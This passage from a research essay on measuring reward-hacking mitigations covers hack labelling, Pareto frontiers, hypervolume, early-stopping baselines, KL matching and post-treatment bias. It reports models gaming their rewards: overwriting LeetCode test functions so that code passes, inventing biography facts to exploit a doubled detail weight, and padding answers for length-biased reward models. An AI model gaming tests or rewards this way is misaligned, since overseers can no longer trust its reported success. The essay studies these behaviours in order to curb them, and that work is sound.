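Later results suggest caution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the same benchmark, describes the capability of the best methods as "comparable" to that of models trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times and report that none fully removed hacking without some effect on capability. The safest conclusion from the original experiment is probably that a perfect monitor reduces capability little, if at all. There is little reason to think that a loophole plus a monitor teaches programming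 better than an environment with no loophole.

### Errors in labelling hacks

The design depends on correct labels, and the LeetCode exploit is unusually easy to label. In other environments, some hacks will be mislabeled as honest successes, which can make a working mitigation appear to harm the model. Suppose a model solves 40% of the test problems honestly and passes another 10% with an exploit that nobody has noticed. Its measured capability is 50%. A mitigation that only stops the exploit lowers this to 40%, even though the model still solves as many problems honestly as before.

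Closing the known loophole doesn't solve this problem, because the original tests may have other gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that test suites used as rewards for code accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model can learn to produce those programs. If the capability test uses the same suite, it will count them as correct.

Wong and colleagues' biography environment shows how badly this can go wrong. The model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for detail (the number of factual claims), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supports) and quality (a judge's rating). The loophole is a doubled weight on detail, which the model exploits by inventing facts. The capability score is the sum of the three parts with equal weights, minus a small deduction for overly simple writing. The table omits this deduction and,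 except for the untrained model, gives averages over ten runs.

| Score | Before training | Clean baseline | Unmitigated baseline | Best judge-based mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.27 |

By this measure, the model that invents most of its facts is the most capable of the four. The mitigation stopped the hacking and roughly tripled correctness compared with the unmitigated baseline, yet it appears to have reduced capability. Wong and colleagues note that the score doesn't specifically penalise the hack, and they report the score's parts separately. For this task, correctness and quality would be better measures of capability than the sum.

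Tasks like these also need a language model to do the labelling, and its mistakes affect the hack rate directly. If a judge catches a share $a$ of real hacks and wrongly flags a share $b$ of honest answers, a true hack rate of $H$ will appear as

$$H_{\text{measured}} = aH + b(1-H).$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, a true rate of 80% appears as 73%, and a true rate of zero appears as 5%. These errors distort the size of an effect, but they don't change the ranking of methods as long as $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model. The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

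The biography environment may produce such uneven errors. Its fact-checker receives only about the first 2,000 tokens of the Wikipedia article and must reject any specific claim that the extract doesn't support. True but obscure facts therefore count as false, which penalizes a model that has learned to include more of them. Wong and colleagues say that shortening the articles made only a small difference in their tests.

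Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 96% of 50 answers in the medical environment (95% confidence interval 86.5% to 98.9%) and with the fact-checker on 88.5% of 139 claims in the biography environment. These checks show that the judges are reasonably accurate overall, but the samples are too small to show whether accuracy differs between mitigations. Testing that would require a separate sample of answers from each model.

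*EvilGenie* used human review to assess three ways of detecting hacks in coding tasks: hidden tests, language-model judges, and checks for edited test files. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The result is less informative about borderline cases, such as a program that handles a few inputs separately for what may be a legitimate reason.

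### Whether to count attempted hacks

Even with perfect information about each answer, researchers have to decide what counts as a hack. The unmitigated LeetCode models hacked on about 79% of attempts under the team's definition, but they tried to overwrite the tests on about 93%. The 79% figure excludes correct answers that included an attempted hack, although a model that routinely tampers with its tests is worrying even when its code works. The definition also affects a monitor's measured accuracy. On answers held back from training, the Claude Haiku judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks and 84% accurate when attempted hacks also counted.

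Deng and colleagues' broader definition also covers any answer, right or wrong, with a harmful test function. Harmful functions include those that accept a trivial placeholder solution, reject the official solution, or are strictly weaker than the hidden tests. The last condition seems too broad. The hidden suite typically has dozens of cases, so a model that solves the problem and adds four sensible tests of its own could be counted as hacking.

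The narrow definition can miss a habit that later turns into hacking, as screening with the exact monitor showed, and the broad one can penalise good programming practice. Reporting all five labels lets readers recalculate the hack rate under either definition.

### Limits of the capability test

A capability test can also fail by being too easy. If the untrained model already solves 95% of the problems, a mitigation that blocks all learning can lower the final score by at most five percentage points, which may be too little to notice. Wong and colleagues therefore require that capability can still rise during training in the clean environment. The LeetCode team also removed training problems that the model solved in all 16 of its initial attempts. The model starts at about 12% on the test problems, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

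A low starting score, however, makes damage to existing abilities harder to see than a failure to learn new ones, because a model that loses every skill it had can fall only 12 points on these problems. Testing on an easier set of problems as well would help to detect such damage.

The test also covers only LeetCode problems, so it can't detect damage to anything else the model does, even on closely related coding tasks. For example, a model that has learned to avoid writing test functions may stop writing them when a user asks for them. Neither the hack rate nor the loophole-closed test would show this, because neither is measured on problems that require the model to write tests.

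## Plotting hack rate against capability

Researchers can plot each model as a point, with hack rate on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. Good models are near the top left, because they rarely hack and solve many problems. A mitigation that only trades capability for less hacking moves a model left and down.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Let $H_a$ be the hack rate of model $a$ and $C_a$ its capability. Model $a$ dominates model $b$ if

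$$H_a \le H_b \quad \text{and} \quad C_a \ge C_b,$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The Pareto frontier of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates.

The invented table below has six models, from two mitigations at three strengths each.

| Model | Mitigation | Hack rate | Capability | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large penalty | 2% | 16% | – |
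| B | Medium penalty | 10% | 21% | – |
| C | Small penalty | 30% | 22% | E |
| D | Strict screening | 8% | 14% | A |
| E | Medium screening | 20% | 24% | – |
| F | Loose screening | 50% | 27% | – |

A, B, E and F form the frontier. A developer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use C or D. The choice among the other four depends on how much more hacking the developer would accept for a gain in capability. For example, E's solve rate is 3 points higher than B's, but its hack rate is 10 points higher.

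Being on the frontier means little when the set of models is small. Without E, for example, model C would be on it too. The model with the lowest hack rate is always on the frontier, even if it solves almost nothing, so an untrained model will usually be on it.

### Comparing curves instead of single settings

If the researchers had tested only the large penalty (A) and strict screening (D), penalties would have looked better on both measures. Testing only the small penalty (C) and medium screening (E) would have made screening look better on both.

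Nearly every mitigation has a setting of this kind, such as the size of a penalty, the threshold at which a monitor flags an attempt, or the weight of a KL term. Changing it can have large effects. Wong and colleagues used unrelated data to set three thresholds for one probe, aiming to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of honest answers. On LeetCode answers, the 1% threshold caught 13% of hacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of other answers, while the 10% threshold caught 88% of hacks but wrongly flagged about 40% of other answers. A result at one threshold therefore doesn't show how the probe performs at the others.

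It is fairer to vary the strength of each method and compare the resulting curves. If one curve is higher at every hack rate, its method is better over the range tested. The two curves in the table cross. Penalties give more capability at hack rates between 2% and 20%, and screening gives more at 20% and above. A developer who will accept at most 10% hacking should choose a penalty, and one who will accept 20% should choose screening.

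Researchers also have to decide how to join the points. A staircase shows, for each hack rate, the best capability any tested model reached at or below that rate. Straight lines between points assume that intermediate settings would give intermediate results. The LeetCode runs give some reason to doubt this, because hacking tended either to dominate a run or to stay near zero.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a curve as a single number. With two measures it is just an area, covering all the points that a method's models dominate, out to a chosen reference point that is worse on both measures. Take a reference point of 100% hacking and zero capability, and write the percentages as fractions. The area for penalties is

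$$0.08 \times 0.16 + 0.20 \times 0.21 + 0.70 \times 0.22 = 0.209.$$

Each term is a vertical strip. Its width is the distance to the next hack rate, and its height is the best capability reached so far. The area for screening is

$$0.12 \times 0.14 + 0.30 \times 0.24 + 0.50 \times 0.27 = 0.224,$$

so screening appears better.

If the reference hack rate is moved to 40%, perhaps because nobody would use a model that hacks more than that, Model F no longer counts and the last strip for each method becomes narrower. Penalties then score 0.077 and screening 0.065, which reverses the ranking. In the first calculation, 0.154 of the penalties' score of 0.209 came from hack rates above 30%, where few developers would want to operate.

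The choice of reference point can reverse the hypervolume ranking when the curves cross, but not when one curve is higher everywhere. Crossing curves are also the case where a single number would be most useful. Researchers who report hypervolume should therefore fix the reference point before they see the results, and show the curves as well.

### Attainment curves

So far each setting has produced one point, but repeated runs of the same setting can end far apart. One training method that Zhao and colleagues tested had an average hack rate of 23.3% at best, with a standard deviation of up to 17.4 points.

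Suppose three runs with the same penalty end at hack rates of 1%, 1% and 45%, with capabilities of 20%, 21% and 16%. Their average is about 16% hacking and 19% capability, which doesn't resemble any of the runs.

Attainment curves, which come from research on optimising several objectives at once, avoid this problem. For each repeat $k$ of the experiment, researchers find the best capability reached without exceeding a hack rate of $h$:

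$$F_k(h) = \max\{\,C_i : H_i \le h\,\},$$

where $i$ runs over the models in that repeat. They set $F_k(h)$ to zero if no model qualifies. The median attainment curve plots the median of $F_k(h)$ over the repeats. In the example, with a limit of 5% hacking, the three values are 20%, 21% and zero, so the median is 20%. The curve for the worst repeat stays at zero until the limit reaches 45%. Together, the two curves show that this penalty usually works well but sometimes fails badly. With only three repeats both are rough, of course.

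### Comparisons that a mitigation must beat

Developers can reduce hacking without any special method, by training less or by using the trained model less often. A mitigation is useful only if it does better than these options, so their results belong on the same plot.

The first option is early stopping. Researchers save the unmitigated model at regular intervals and plot every saved version. The unmitigated model should learn about as well as the clean baseline until it finds the exploit. If a mitigated model ends up no more capable than the last version saved before hacking began, the developer could have done at least as well by stopping training there. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) suggests early stopping as one use for its tool for detecting hacking during training, so some researchers already treat early stopping as a mitigation.

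Choosing the best checkpoint after training requires accurate hack labels, which the mitigation may not have had. A fair comparison would use the mitigation's own monitor to decide when to stop training.

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the model changes less over the same number of steps. Comparing a mitigation with a lower learning rate matters most when the mitigation weakens the updates as a side effect, as heavy screening does. Wong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other training settings once, for performance in the coding environment, and used the same settings for every intervention. This makes the interventions comparable with each other, but a lower learning rate alone might have done as well as some of them.

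The third option is to choose a model at random for each request. Suppose a developer uses the unmitigated model with probability $\lambda$ and the starting model otherwise. If $H_0$ and $C_0$ describe the starting model and $H_u$ and $C_u$ the unmitigated one, the combination has

$$H = (1-\lambda)H_0 + \lambda H_u, \qquad C = (1-\lambda)C_0 + \lambda C_u.$$

Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between the two models. Probably no one would deploy this, but a mitigation on or below the line does no better than choosing randomly between the two models.

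Here is an invented example. The starting model never hacks and solves 12% of problems. The unmitigated model hacks on 80% of attempts and solves 24% when the loophole is closed. A mitigated model hacks on 20% and solves 15%. Its developers could truthfully report that they cut hacking by three quarters and that the model solves a quarter more problems than before training. But with $\lambda = 0.25$, random choice gives

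$$H = 0.25 \times 80\% = 20\%, \qquad C = 0.75 \times 12\% + 0.25 \times 24\% = 15\%,$$

which is exactly the same result. A mitigated model that solved 21% at the same hack rate would be 6 points above the line.

This line is a weak test if the unmitigated model learned to hack instead of learning to do the task. That model may then be no more capable than the starting model, so the starting model would dominate every other point on the line. In that case, the comparisons that matter are with the starting model and with early stopping.

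Some mitigations produce models that are worse than the untrained model. When Wong and colleagues applied an ordinary probe-based penalty in the coding environment, most runs still hacked, and average capability ended slightly below that of the untrained model. On average, the untrained model was therefore better on both hack rate and capability. A similar penalty based on a language-model judge left capability slightly above the untrained model's but far below the clean baseline.

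### ODIN and answer length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of comparing whole curves. It studies needlessly long answers from chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer and then supplies the reward. In the paper's test data, people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. A reward model can learn this tendency, and the chat model can then earn more reward by padding its answers.

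Language models used as judges share the bias, so padding also raises the scores meant to measure quality. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted quality against average answer length and counted a method as better only if it scored higher at the same length.

For quality, they asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B, on 300 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 saw every pair in both orders. A win required the trained model to win in one order and at least tie in the other. The score was

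$$\text{Win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}.$$

A model that does as well as Vicuna scores 50, and one with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties against it scores 70. The scale runs from −50 to 150, so the score isn't a percentage.

For PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the team swept the learning rate, the KL weight, two kinds of clipping and the number of answers collected per round. The full grid has 324 combinations, and one run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, so completing it would take roughly 28,500 GPU-hours. They didn't finish all the runs with the smallest KL weight. With ReMax, a simpler algorithm, most of the first models gave answers longer than 225 tokens, so the team added more KL weights to fill in the rest of the curve. They evaluated up to three saved versions of each run and plotted all of them, so the comparison includes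 a limited form of early stopping.

They first tested how much ordinary tuning could achieve:

| Change | Effect on quality and length |
|---|---|
| Larger KL weight | Prevents excessive length but lowers the score; has little effect when combined with reward clipping |
| Tighter PPO clipping, which limits how strongly one update can reinforce an answer | Raises the frontier by about 2.5 points; shows no clear trend when combined with reward clipping |
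| More training on answers from an older version of the model | Makes answers longer, with lower scores near the starting length |
| Reward clipping, which caps very high rewards | Raises PPO scores near the starting length if the cap is well chosen; a cap that is too low hinders learning |
| Length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token | Raises the frontier, but less than ODIN does |

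As in the LeetCode runs, KL regularisation would look successful if judged only by the behaviour it suppresses. The team also found no simple rule for tuning these settings together.

Their own method gives the reward model two outputs, which together predict people's preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the team then discards the first and uses the second as the reward. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some preference for length probably remains. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

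With both algorithms, ODIN's frontier was higher than the baseline's at every length from 210 tokens up (Vicuna's answers averaged 220). The baselines included runs with reward clipping and length penalties, so they had a larger search and used more compute.

The team then picked models from each frontier that gave answers of similar average length, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and asked eight college students to compare the answers, using 60 prompts per comparison. The students preferred the ODIN models at all three lengths, and by a wider margin as length increased. This is good evidence that the advantage isn't just specific to GPT-4.

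The benchmark results are less impressive. At 260 tokens, the model trained with the ordinary reward scored higher on two of the four benchmarks, although Chen and colleagues write that their models could do better at every length. ODIN led by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a test of truthfulness, but nearly all the other differences were under half a point.

This design compares quality at the same answer length, whereas matching models on capability compares how much they hack at the same quality. Both comparisons can use the same curves. But length is an imperfect sign of hacking, because a question may need a long answer and a short answer may still flatter the user. In the coding environments, researchers can label each hack directly, so they don't need a proxy.

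### Frontiers in later work

Later papers mostly report the two measures without the curves. *From Rebound to Remedy* lists hack rate and accuracy for each method in one table, and *Countdown-Code* plots hack rate and true reward in separate panels. Wong and colleagues did vary the strength of their interventions, trying penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct answer, several thresholds, and penalties proportional to the monitor's score. They measured strength as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, and found that stronger interventions went with less hacking (correlation −0.65). But their main figures for this sweep show the share of runs that hacked or degenerated, not how much capability the other runs lost with each increase in strength.

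*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studies agents that play video games, control simulated robots and navigate grids, and draws a Pareto frontier. The table gives its results for five mitigations. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much performance a developer would lose by instead choosing at random between two other agents to reach the same reduction in hacking.

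| Mitigation | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance | Loss with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Reward rebalancing | 32.4% | 3.2% | – |
| Multi-objective rewards | 41.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% | – |

Reward rebalancing dominates behavioural constraints, and the other four mitigations are on the frontier. Shihab and colleagues call the combined approach the best available trade-off, but being on the frontier doesn't make it better than the other mitigations there. A developer who can't accept a 9% loss of performance would reasonably prefer reward rebalancing.

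Choosing at random between two options would beat two of the four mitigations on the frontier. Using the combined approach about 40% of the time and reward rebalancing otherwise would match the reduction in hacking from multi-objective rewards, with a capability loss of 5.6% instead of 6.8%. A different mix of the same two would beat adversarial training. A mix of reward rebalancing and no mitigation would beat behavioural constraints. These calculations assume that all the percentages are relative to the same unmitigated agents.

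The combined approach probably beats the line between an untrained and an unmitigated agent. If an untrained agent never hacks and achieves nothing, choosing randomly between the two agents would give up 54.6% of performance for the same reduction in hacking. Early stopping could be a harder comparison, and the paper doesn't include it. Hacking usually emerged in the middle of training, between episodes 200 and 800, so an agent stopped before then might have hacked very little.

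There are other reasons not to rely on this frontier:

- Each mitigation appears at only one strength, and the individual results have no error ranges, although the overall effect is statistically significant.
- It isn't clear whether "performance" means the proxy reward or the true one. If it means the proxy, some of the loss is just the reward that agents used to get by hacking.
- In three simulated applications, mitigation reduced hacking from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%. However these figures pair up, the reduction is at least 64%, which is more than any point on the frontier. The agents kept 82–97% of their performance, so the extra reduction may have had a higher price.

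Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their mitigation results reflect favourable conditions and expect worse trade-offs in real use.

### Selection and unequal tuning

A frontier keeps only the best results, so it tends to keep lucky ones. Suppose two methods have the same hack rate and a true capability of 20% at every setting, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 runs will average about 22.3% and the best of 50 about 24.5%. A method run 50 times will therefore appear about 2.2 points better than one run 5 times, only because it was run more often. Luck in the hack rate has the same effect, since a run in which the model happened not to find the exploit will also look good.

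The obvious remedy is to choose the settings from one set of runs, train again at those settings with new seeds, and plot only the new results. Testing the original models on new problems takes less compute, but it removes only the luck from testing, not the luck from training. The human ratings in *ODIN* are a partial check of this sort. They don't depend on GPT-4's errors, but they reuse the selected models on prompts drawn from the same 300. Attainment curves don't remove the problem either, because each repeat still contributes only its best settings.

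Unequal tuning makes this bias differ between methods. ODIN's baselines had the larger search, so the bias worked against the new method, which makes its advantage more convincing. The bias is more worrying when researchers tune their own method carefully and run the alternatives once at default settings. Papers should at least report how many runs each method had. If the numbers differ, researchers can repeatedly draw the same number of runs at random from each method, compute the frontiers each time, and average them.

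Methods given the same number of runs may still not be equally well tuned, because some may use better information. For the medical and biography environments, Wong and colleagues chose the probes' final thresholds using labelled answers from those same environments. They acknowledge this and suggest that they could have used false-alarm rates from early in training instead. A KL penalty needs no labels to run, but a fair comparison with these probes would make the same labelled answers available for choosing its weight.

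## Comparing methods at equal capability

One model may hack less than another only because it learned less, and a plot of hack rate against capability doesn't show whether this is the reason. Researchers can test this explanation with a matched comparison, which compares the hack rates of equally capable models. They can match models in several ways, but some of these don't make capability equal.

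| What researchers match | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | Number of updates and training problems | How much the model learned from them |
| End of learning (training until both measures level off) | Both models have finished learning | Final capability and the steps needed |
| True reward of saved versions | Capability when the models are compared | Steps, and the route the model took |
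| KL divergence from the starting model | Overall change in the model's answers | What the change consists of |
| Points on interpolated frontiers | Capability, at any level both curves cover | Steps and the strength of the mitigation |
| Capability, by regression adjustment | Capability, if the regression has the right form | Everything left out of the regression |

### An example where the ranking reverses

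Suppose researchers train one model with mitigation A and one with mitigation B, and save a checkpoint of each every 100 training steps. They measure each checkpoint's capability on a test whose loopholes have been closed. The figures below are invented.

| Steps | A: hack rate | A: capability | A: KL | B: hack rate | B: capability | B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 5 | 4% | 18% | 10 |
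| 200 | 3% | 16% | 10 | 9% | 21% | 20 |
| 300 | 8% | 18% | 15 | 14% | 23% | 30 |
| 400 | 15% | 20% | 20 | 20% | 24% | 40 |

A always hacks less than B after the same number of steps, but this is because A learns more slowly. When both models reach 18% capability, B has the lower hack rate, at 4% after 100 steps compared with 8% after 300 steps for A. Matching on KL gives mixed results, with A hacking slightly less at a KL of 10 and B hacking less at 20.

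B passes 20% capability between its first two saved versions, so its hack rate at that level can be estimated by interpolation. Since 20% is two thirds of the way from 18% to 21%, the estimated hack rate is two thirds of the way from 4% to 9%, or about 7%, compared with 15% for A. A developer could get this result by using B's 200-step version for two thirds of requests and its 100-step version for the rest, so the estimate doesn't depend on how an untested version would behave.

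Regression uses all eight versions at once. The simplest form is

$$H = \theta_0 + \theta_1 Z + \theta_2 C,$$

where $H$ is the hack rate, $C$ is capability, and $Z$ is 0 for A and 1 for B. Least squares gives $\theta_1 \approx -5.9$, meaning that B hacks about 5.9 points less at equal capability. Without the capability term, B appears to hack 5 points more. But the regression assumes that hack rate rises with capability in a straight line, with the same slope for both methods. It also treats the eight versions as independent, although they come from only two runs.

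A developer choosing between these models would probably want B. Its 200-step version hacks less than A's 400-step version, solves slightly more problems and needs half the training.

### Training until learning stops

Comparing models after the same number of training steps is less misleading if both have finished learning. Wong and colleagues chose training lengths that they expected to be long enough for any hacking to become fully established, and they checked this directly for one intervention, training on easier problems.

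The untrained model solved 49% of the easier set and about 20% of the standard problems. Doubling the easy-problem runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed hack rates or accuracy, and no difference was statistically significant.

This is fairly good evidence against a simple delay. The extra 400 steps are almost six times the average delay of about 70 steps, so runs that were only a little late had time to catch up. Weaker learning doesn't explain the result either, because accuracy on the same test problems was about 4 points higher after training with the easier problems (p = 0.03).

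The evidence is limited, though, because only about four of the ten unmonitored runs had not already started hacking before the extra steps. If each of those four had a 50% chance of starting during the extra steps, all four would still avoid it about 6% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about penalties and screening on the standard problems, where false flags could slow learning much more.

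Learning curves can also level off for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. If the learning rate falls to zero on a schedule, every curve goes flat. GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group earn equal rewards, so a model whose answers have become very uniform may never try the exploit, however long training continues. Two models that have both finished learning may still differ in capability, so researchers may also need to match them in another way.

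### Matching saved versions on capability

The most direct approach is to compare saved versions with the same capability, but a model can pass the same level twice during training. Suppose an unmitigated model's capability rises from 12% to 22%, then falls to 15% as hacking displaces honest learning. It passes 18% on the way up, when it hardly hacks, and again on the way down, when it hacks a lot. Almost any mitigation would look useless compared with the first version but good compared with the second. A mitigated model can also pass the same level twice, as the inoculation-prompted model in *Countdown-Code* did. Researchers should decide in advance which version to use, or report both.

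Researchers should also match methods on a test with the loophole closed. True reward measured with the loophole open partly reflects the hack rate, so matching on it would hide some of the difference they are trying to measure.

Research on image generation has used this kind of comparison. Training an image model on a reward can make its pictures match their prompts better but vary less. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different methods handled common and rare prompts at a constant Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality and variety. Otherwise, a method could have looked better just because it gave up more variety.

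### Matching on distance from the starting model

For a trained model $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_0$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

For each answer $y$ that the trained model produces, the formula compares the probability of $y$ under the two models, then averages over answers and prompts. The result is zero if the models behave identically. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

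Its use as a yardstick for reward hacking largely goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score was close to

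$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, as further optimisation increasingly exploits the proxy's errors. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

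KL was a good measure of optimisation within a single method. For example, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different algorithms. Changes unrelated to the reward can raise KL for no benefit, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

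The same objection applies to mitigations, because learning to hack and learning to program can require very different amounts of KL. In the LeetCode environment, the hack rate rose from at most 0.09% to about 79%. Any model that changes this much must have a KL of at least

$$0.79 \ln\frac{0.79}{0.0009} + 0.21 \ln\frac{0.21}{0.9991} \approx 5.0 \text{ nats}$$

per answer. By the same formula, doubling the share of problems solved from 12% to 24% requires at least 0.05 nats. Actual training will use more than these minimums. But no model with a KL below 5 can hack as often as the unmitigated models did, so a comparison at such a low KL could miss a large difference between methods.

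Later work extends these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats KL and the amount of preference data as separate budgets. Models matched on KL may have used proxies trained on different amounts of data, and Gao and colleagues found that more data led to better gold scores.

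### Why matching can create bias

The main statistical objection to matching on capability is that the mitigation affects capability. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, the mitigation has arrows to both capability and hacking. Capability also has an arrow to hacking, because a model that can solve a problem has less need of the exploit. A hidden cause, such as luck in exploration, has arrows to both capability and hacking. No arrow points to the mitigation, because the researchers decide which runs receive it.

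Comparing only runs with equal capability can introduce post-treatment bias. Luck is independent of the mitigation across all runs, but if the mitigation slows learning, a mitigated run needs more luck to reach the same capability as an unmitigated one. The comparison is then between luckier mitigated runs and less lucky unmitigated ones.

In the invented example below, half of the runs are lucky, meaning that exploration turns up both good solutions and the exploit. The mitigation lowers capability by 4 points and doesn't affect hacking. For simplicity, capability doesn't affect hacking either.

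| Run | Capability | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated, lucky | 24% | 60% |
| Unmitigated, unlucky | 20% | 20% |
| Mitigated, lucky | 20% | 60% |
| Mitigated, unlucky | 16% | 20% |

The average hack rate is 40% with or without the mitigation. But a researcher who compares only the runs at 20% capability will conclude that the mitigation triples hacking. The error would reverse if lucky runs found honest solutions early and never needed the exploit. The two hack rates would then swap, and the mitigation would appear to cut hacking by two thirds.

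*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a similar medical example. Among patients who develop kidney failure, 30% of those treated and 24% of those untreated have a heart attack, although the treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) uses a real experiment to show how large the distortion can be. The researchers recruited 1,234 people to read a short biography of a state judge. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This added information lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far participants thought the judge's ideology was from their own, the estimate shrank to 0.06 and was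 no longer significant. Among participants who felt close to the judge, the apparent effect reversed to an increase of 0.26. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without it.

When a model learns to exploit the reward instead of learning the intended task, its low final capability is partly a result of hacking. Matching methods on final capability then removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

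### When a matched difference has a causal meaning

A matched comparison can still estimate a well-defined quantity, the controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as

$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}\{Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)\}.$$

$Y(1,m)$ is the hack rate a run would have if researchers applied the mitigation and set the run's capability to $m$, and $Y(0,m)$ is the hack rate at the same capability without the mitigation. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016) recommends comparing the two to rule out competing explanations, such as that a model hacks less only because it learned less.

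To estimate a mitigation's effect on hacking at equal capability from ordinary runs, researchers must measure and adjust for every common cause of capability and hacking. Randomizing the mitigation isn't enough, because capability isn't randomized. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the same warning about unobserved common causes. Using the same random seeds for both methods removes differences in the order of problems, but some random variation will remain. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varied even between repeats of the same set-up.

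A better solution is for researchers to control capability themselves. They could decide in advance to stop every run when it reaches 20% on the loophole-closed test, or apply the same rule afterwards to saved versions. Lucky runs will get there sooner, but each group keeps all its runs, so the mix of lucky and unlucky runs stays the same. The bias in the example came from discarding runs that didn't end at 20%, and it will return if some runs never reach the target and researchers leave them out. Capability scores are also noisy, so some runs will stop too soon because of a lucky score. Researchers should therefore retest the chosen versions on new problems.

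Another option is to first train models in a clean environment to different, randomly chosen levels of capability, then open the loophole and apply the mitigation. Matching on capability measured before the mitigation begins doesn't create post-treatment bias. This answers the slightly different question of how the mitigation works for models that start at a given level of capability.

Researchers can also compare a mitigation with a control that might impair learning in a similar way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning, trains each control model with the same settings and seed as the model of interest and changes only the answers in the training data. It also reports correlations of −0.04 to −0.27 between changes in capability and changes in behaviour, so models that lost more capability tended to change slightly more in behaviour.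 The controls are stronger evidence because they isolate the effect of the training data's content. For a penalty, a similar control would be a monitor that flags attempts at random, at the same rate as the real monitor. Wong and colleagues' simulated monitor with 50% accuracy comes close, because its labels contain no information about which attempts are hacks.

Even an unbiased matched difference may depend on the capability level at which the methods are compared. In the first example, B hacks 4 points less than A at 18% capability and nearly 8 points less at 20%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this an interaction, which gives the controlled direct effect a different value at each level. Researchers can allow for it in a regression by adding a term $\theta_3 ZC$, which makes the difference at capability $m$ equal to $\theta_1 + \theta_3 m$. They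 should report the capability level they used, and preferably give the difference at several levels.

### Reporting the total effect first

Comparing all mitigated runs with all unmitigated ones avoids post-treatment bias. If researchers assign the mitigation at random, or at least independently of anything that affects the outcome, the average differences in hack rate and capability are unbiased estimates of the mitigation's total effects. Papers should report these differences first. In the example with lucky and unlucky runs, they correctly show a 4-point loss of capability and no change in hacking.

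The total effects also describe what a developer would get by adopting the mitigation. A matched comparison is then useful as evidence of why hacking changed. Readers need to know how the researchers matched the models, at what level of capability, and how many runs they left out.

### When the models have no capability level in common

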